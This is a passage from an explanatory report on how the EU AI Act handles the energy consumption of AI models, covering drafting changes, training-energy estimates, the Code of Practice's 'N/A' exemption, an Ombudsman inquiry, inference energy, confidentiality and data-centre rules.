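| Article 12(2a): high-risk systems can log energy consumption and allow measurement of resource use | No logging duty | Dropped |
| Article 41(1b): the Commission sets a common method for reporting the consumption of high-risk systems | A request for standards, in Article 40(2), which companies need not follow | Made voluntary |
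| Article 29a(g): deployers assess foreseeable harm to the environment | A lighter impact assessment, in Article 27, without the environment | Dropped |
| Article 28b(2)(a): providers of foundation models reduce foreseeable risks, including to the environment | Providers of models with systemic risk assess and mitigate systemic risks; the definition does not name the environment | Weakened |
| Article 28b(2)(d), first part: providers use standards to reduce the energy use, resource use and waste of foundation models | A request for standards on energy-efficient development, in Article 40(2), and codes of conduct | Made voluntary |
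| Article 28b(2)(d), second part: foundation models allow the measurement and logging of energy and resource consumption | Providers of general-purpose models document known or estimated energy consumption, in Article 53 and Annex XI, with an exception for open-source models | Weakened |

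## Disputes over measuring, reporting and publishing the energy figures

The negotiators left the method for calculating a model's energy consumption to later measures and left much of the duty open to interpretation. Since 2025 the argument has been about whether companies can produce a reliable figure, whether all of them must produce one, whether the figure covers inference, and who may see it.

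### Estimating the electricity used in training

The Commission official Irina Orssich thought it was hardly possible to measure energy use, while the Oeko-Institut considered the existing methods workable. Energy use in training, at least, can be calculated with simple arithmetic, which supports the Oeko-Institut's view.

The Act's threshold for systemic risk is a training run of 10^25 floating-point operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, allowing for time spent waiting for data, such a run takes 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. If each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts, the chips use about 4.9 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Cooling and power losses in the building might add another fifth, bringing the total to about 5.8 GWh. The result depends heavily on the assumed speed.

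| Operations per second per chip, in practice | Chip-hours | Electricity, with building overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^14 | 9.3 million | 7.8 GWh |
| 4 × 10^14 | 6.9 million | 5.8 GWh |
| 5 × 10^14 | 5.6 million | 4.7 GWh |

The estimate covers only the main chips in one successful run. It leaves out the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, and if these added 50% to the power use, the total would be nearly 9 GWh. It also omits failed runs, trials on smaller models, the computing that produces artificial training data, and the manufacture of the chips. A developer that counts its failed runs and trials could report a much higher total than a competitor that leaves them out, even if their models are similar.

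In *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), Ebert, Alder, Herbrich and colleagues recommended measuring the electricity used by whole servers. That would include the equipment around the chips, but leave open whether failed runs and trials count.

### The search for a common method

The Commission could decide such questions in a delegated act, but it had not adopted one when the Code of Practice appeared in July 2025, and it was still gathering information in spring 2026. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reported a consultation of AI developers, open until 15 May, to inform a study the Commission ordered on energy-efficient and low-emission AI. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the study should contribute to a measurement framework for the Act's energy provisions and to the design of a possible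 label for AI's energy use and emissions.

The Commission asked developers, deployers, and suppliers of components and services whether companies can get the data they need and which performance indicators would be suitable. It believes a full picture requires data on computational resources, electricity consumption and hardware, although the negotiators had dropped the type of hardware from the Act's list.

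The choice of indicator could determine which models look efficient. Suppose Model A uses 1 joule per token (a word or piece of a word) and needs 1,000 tokens to answer a question, while Model B uses 2 joules per token and needs 200. A label showing energy per token would favour Model A, although it uses 1,000 joules per answer and Model B uses only 400. A label showing energy per answer would avoid this, but the result would depend on which questions the testers chose.

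The AI Office plans to publish a summary of the consultation based on aggregated data, without quoting respondents. This may encourage companies to be frank, but outsiders will not learn which companies think the figures cannot be obtained.

Harmonised standards offered no quicker solution, since the Bundesnetzagentur still listed those on energy as undelivered in 2026. Arcep (2025), the French telecommunications regulator, supported such standards, telling the Commission that they could include a common framework for measuring AI's environmental impact.

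The way Europe writes AI standards has drawn a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about the work. She found no maladministration, according to the case record that accompanies the European Commission's reply (2026). The case concerned AI standards in general, but openness matters for energy too, because a small choice, such as whether to count trial runs, can change a company's energy figure considerably.

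### The exemption for missing supplier data

For now, providers that follow the Code of Practice choose their own method and describe it. The Code's chapter on transparency, by Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, includes a form that providers may use for their documentation. These are the entries that bear on energy:

| Entry | What the provider records | Exemption |
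|---|---|---|
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, measured or estimated, to at least two significant figures | "N/A" if an estimate is impossible because a compute or hardware supplier has not given critical information |
| Method for the energy figure | How the provider measured or estimated it, or what type of information is missing | None |
| Computation used for inference | Floating-point operations for a benchmark task | None |
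| Method for the inference figure | The task and the hardware | None |
| Training time | For the AI Office, the number of days and of chip-days for each type of chip; for national authorities, a range of months | None |
| Computation used for training | For the AI Office, at least two significant figures; for national authorities, the order of magnitude | None |

Many developers rent their computing power and cannot read the electricity meters in the data centres they use. The exemption in the first row addresses this problem. Without it, a company with no basis for an estimate might invent a number, which would be less useful to a regulator than an admitted gap.

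Such companies should be rare, though, because the form also requires chip-days by type of chip. The training run above took about 290,000 chip-days. A developer that knew this and the chip's power draw, but not the building's overhead, could assume an overhead factor between 1.1 and 1.5 and estimate 5.3 to 7.3 GWh. That range is narrower than the one from guessing the chips' speed, and the Act allows such estimates. The exemption would help hardly anyone who can complete the rest of the form if it were read strictly, but a loose reading would excuse any cloud customer whose supplier declined to answer, and such customers would have little reason to demand the data in their contracts.

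The AI Office can use the same entries to check the energy figures, by multiplying the chip-days by the chips' power and a plausible overhead. National authorities get much less information. The figure they receive for computation is an order of magnitude, which can hide a tenfold difference, so they could not tell whether an energy figure was roughly right.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP who had followed the Act through the negotiations, wanted the exemption removed. On 29 July 2025 he wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of digital policy, calling it a last-minute loophole contrary to the law, according to Bertuzzi's *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (2025). He asked the Commission to correct this when it assessed the Code. Three days later the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code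 adequate, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it. This answer has some merit, because outside experts had drafted the Code and companies were deciding whether to sign that particular text. But Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, which seems hard to do without looking at the obligations one by one.

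That autumn, Lagodinsky argued in a complaint to the Ombudsman that the exemption breached the Act's binding text and made its transparency obligations unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). Anjinho opened case 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*.

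Ombudswoman Anjinho asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy and to explain why it could not assess individual elements of the Code. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* also records that she asked how the Commission would decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act. Lagodinsky had suggested this so that the Code would apply uniformly across the EU. Approval would have helped Lagodinsky's cause only if the exemption had been removed first, since otherwise the Commission would have given the exemption general validity.

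Anjinho closed the inquiry in October 2026. In the European Ombudsman's announcement, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), she encouraged the Commission to achieve what the Act intends for energy data. The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act, so closing the inquiry did not by itself remove the exemption.

In 2025 the Commission told Energy Daily and other media that companies signing the Code would have less paperwork and more legal certainty, but under the Code's terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Since August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to reject an unjustified "N/A" and seek a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, October 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limitation period, up to a maximum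 of ten years. Signatories must keep old versions of their documentation until ten years after a model's release, so officials could question today's blank entries well into the 2030s.

### Inference, water and emissions

A popular model can use far more electricity in operation (inference) than in training. The hypothetical chatbot described earlier, with a billion questions a day, would use as much electricity in about 20 days as the 5.8 GWh training run. If the "energy consumption of the model" excludes inference, the reporting duty doesn't cover most of the electricity that such a product uses.

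Annex XI can be read as either including or excluding the energy used for inference, such as answering users' questions. Point 2(e) does not mention training, which suggests that the drafters meant energy consumption broadly. However, the introduction to point 2 refers to the process of developing the model, and inference is not development. Ebert and colleagues considered that the adopted text did not address inference and proposed an interpretation that would bring it back into the reporting duty.

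In a footnote to the Code's form, Oliver and Bommasani accept the broader reading in principle, counting energy used in both training and inference as part of the model's energy consumption. The Commission seems to agree, since it found the Code adequate and its 2026 consultation also covered operational use. In practice, however, the footnote requires providers to record only the computation for a benchmark task, because inference energy depends on more than the model itself.

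A regulator could not work out a model's energy consumption from that number alone. The form's example figure is 5.1 × 10^17 operations. On chips with the speed and power assumed for training, a task of that size would use about 0.3 kilowatt-hours. If the chips ran at a tenth of that speed while drawing the same power, which can happen when they serve few users at once, it would use about 3 kilowatt-hours. To calculate annual consumption, the regulator would also need to know how much people use the model, and the form has no entry for this.

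The footnote's reasoning is convincing for models that customers download and run on their own machines, because the provider does not control the hardware and may never learn how much the model is used. It is much less convincing for a company that runs its own chatbot and pays for the computing. That company could report or at least estimate last year's consumption, and the Act already requires it to keep the documentation up to date.

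Newer products make the gap more important. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026), which compares laws around the world, uses web search and reasoning models as case studies of AI's environmental impact. Both consume electricity mainly when people use them. A search engine may generate an AI answer that the user did not ask for, and a reasoning model may produce thousands of intermediate words before it replies. The paper proposes rights to environments without generative AI and to green AI models. These rights would go well beyond documentation by letting people avoid some of the consumption.

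Even a complete electricity figure would not show the emissions. The 5.8 GWh training run would cause about 290 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 2,900 tonnes on one that emits 500 grams. The form has no entry for the data centre's location or power source, so the AI Office could not calculate the emissions from the file alone. Water use also varies with the climate and the cooling system.

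*Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive*, a policy brief on AI's environmental footprint, also lists the minerals needed for hardware and the effect of data centres on biodiversity. The Act requires no figures on these. The label the Commission is considering might cover emissions, but Article 53(5) lets the Commission set methods only for items already in Annex XI. A compulsory emissions label would probably need another legal basis.

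### Trade secrets and public comparison

Companies have a plausible reason to keep energy figures confidential, because a competitor could use them to estimate how much a developer had invested in a model. The competitor would recover the 6.9 million chip-hours from 5.8 GWh, an assumed overhead of 1.2 and a chip power of 0.7 kilowatts. It could then guess the chips' speed to estimate the amount of computation, and from that the investment. Under the Code, the AI Office may request only what is strictly necessary for its tasks and must state its purpose. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation but does not require it.

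Secrecy limits what the duty can achieve. A hospital or city council that wants to buy an efficient model cannot compare the files, and researchers cannot check whether a company's public claims match what it told the regulator. According to the policy brief, technology companies still restrict access to the data needed to understand AI's consumption. A regulator could act on confidential figures, but the public would have trouble judging whether it had acted sensibly. Freedom-of-information requests would not help much, because the AI Office does not hold a file until it asks for one.

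A compromise seems possible in which a public register gives energy figures as ranges. The form already gives national authorities coarser figures on computation than it gives the AI Office. Broad ranges would protect the developer's secrets but would not show which of two similar models uses less energy. For inference, energy per standard task would be more useful to buyers and would reveal less about the investment in training. The Parliament's 2023 text did not require publication either, so campaigners for a public register are asking for more than its negotiators had a mandate to demand.

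### What data-centre law can add

Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, the EU already collects energy and water figures from data centres whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts of power, whatever they run. Operators can meter a building's electricity, so these figures should be more reliable than an estimate of one AI model's energy use. They also include some of the local effects that the AI Act leaves out.

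The Commission has been extending these rules. *EU tells Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a dispute over nuclear power had delayed a sustainability label for data centres. The *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (European Commission, 2026) followed in September. The Commission is also considering minimum performance standards, on which the public can comment until 14 December (European Commission, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). Such standards could require data centres to become more efficient, whereas the AI Act requires model providers only to document the energy they use.

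Stanciuc (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*, that the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports had filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on public access to environmental information. The newsroom objects that EU rules keep the consumption of individual data centres secret. A successful complaint would help people who live near a data centre, but it would not tell them how much electricity a particular AI model uses.

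A data centre's total energy use does not show how much a single model used, because many customers and models share the same equipment. A data centre that consumes 100 GWh a year might train one model, answer questions with several others, and store films and company records. To divide the total, the operator would need records of which chips each customer and model used and for how long, and a rule for dividing the energy used for cooling. *AI's environmental footprint*, an explainer from the French telecommunications company Orange, gives this sharing as a reason the impact of a single AI system is hard to measure.

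A developer may also train a model in one data centre and run it in many others, some of them outside the EU. The directive does not apply to a data centre in Texas, but the AI Act's documentation duty covers a model trained there if its provider places it on the EU market.
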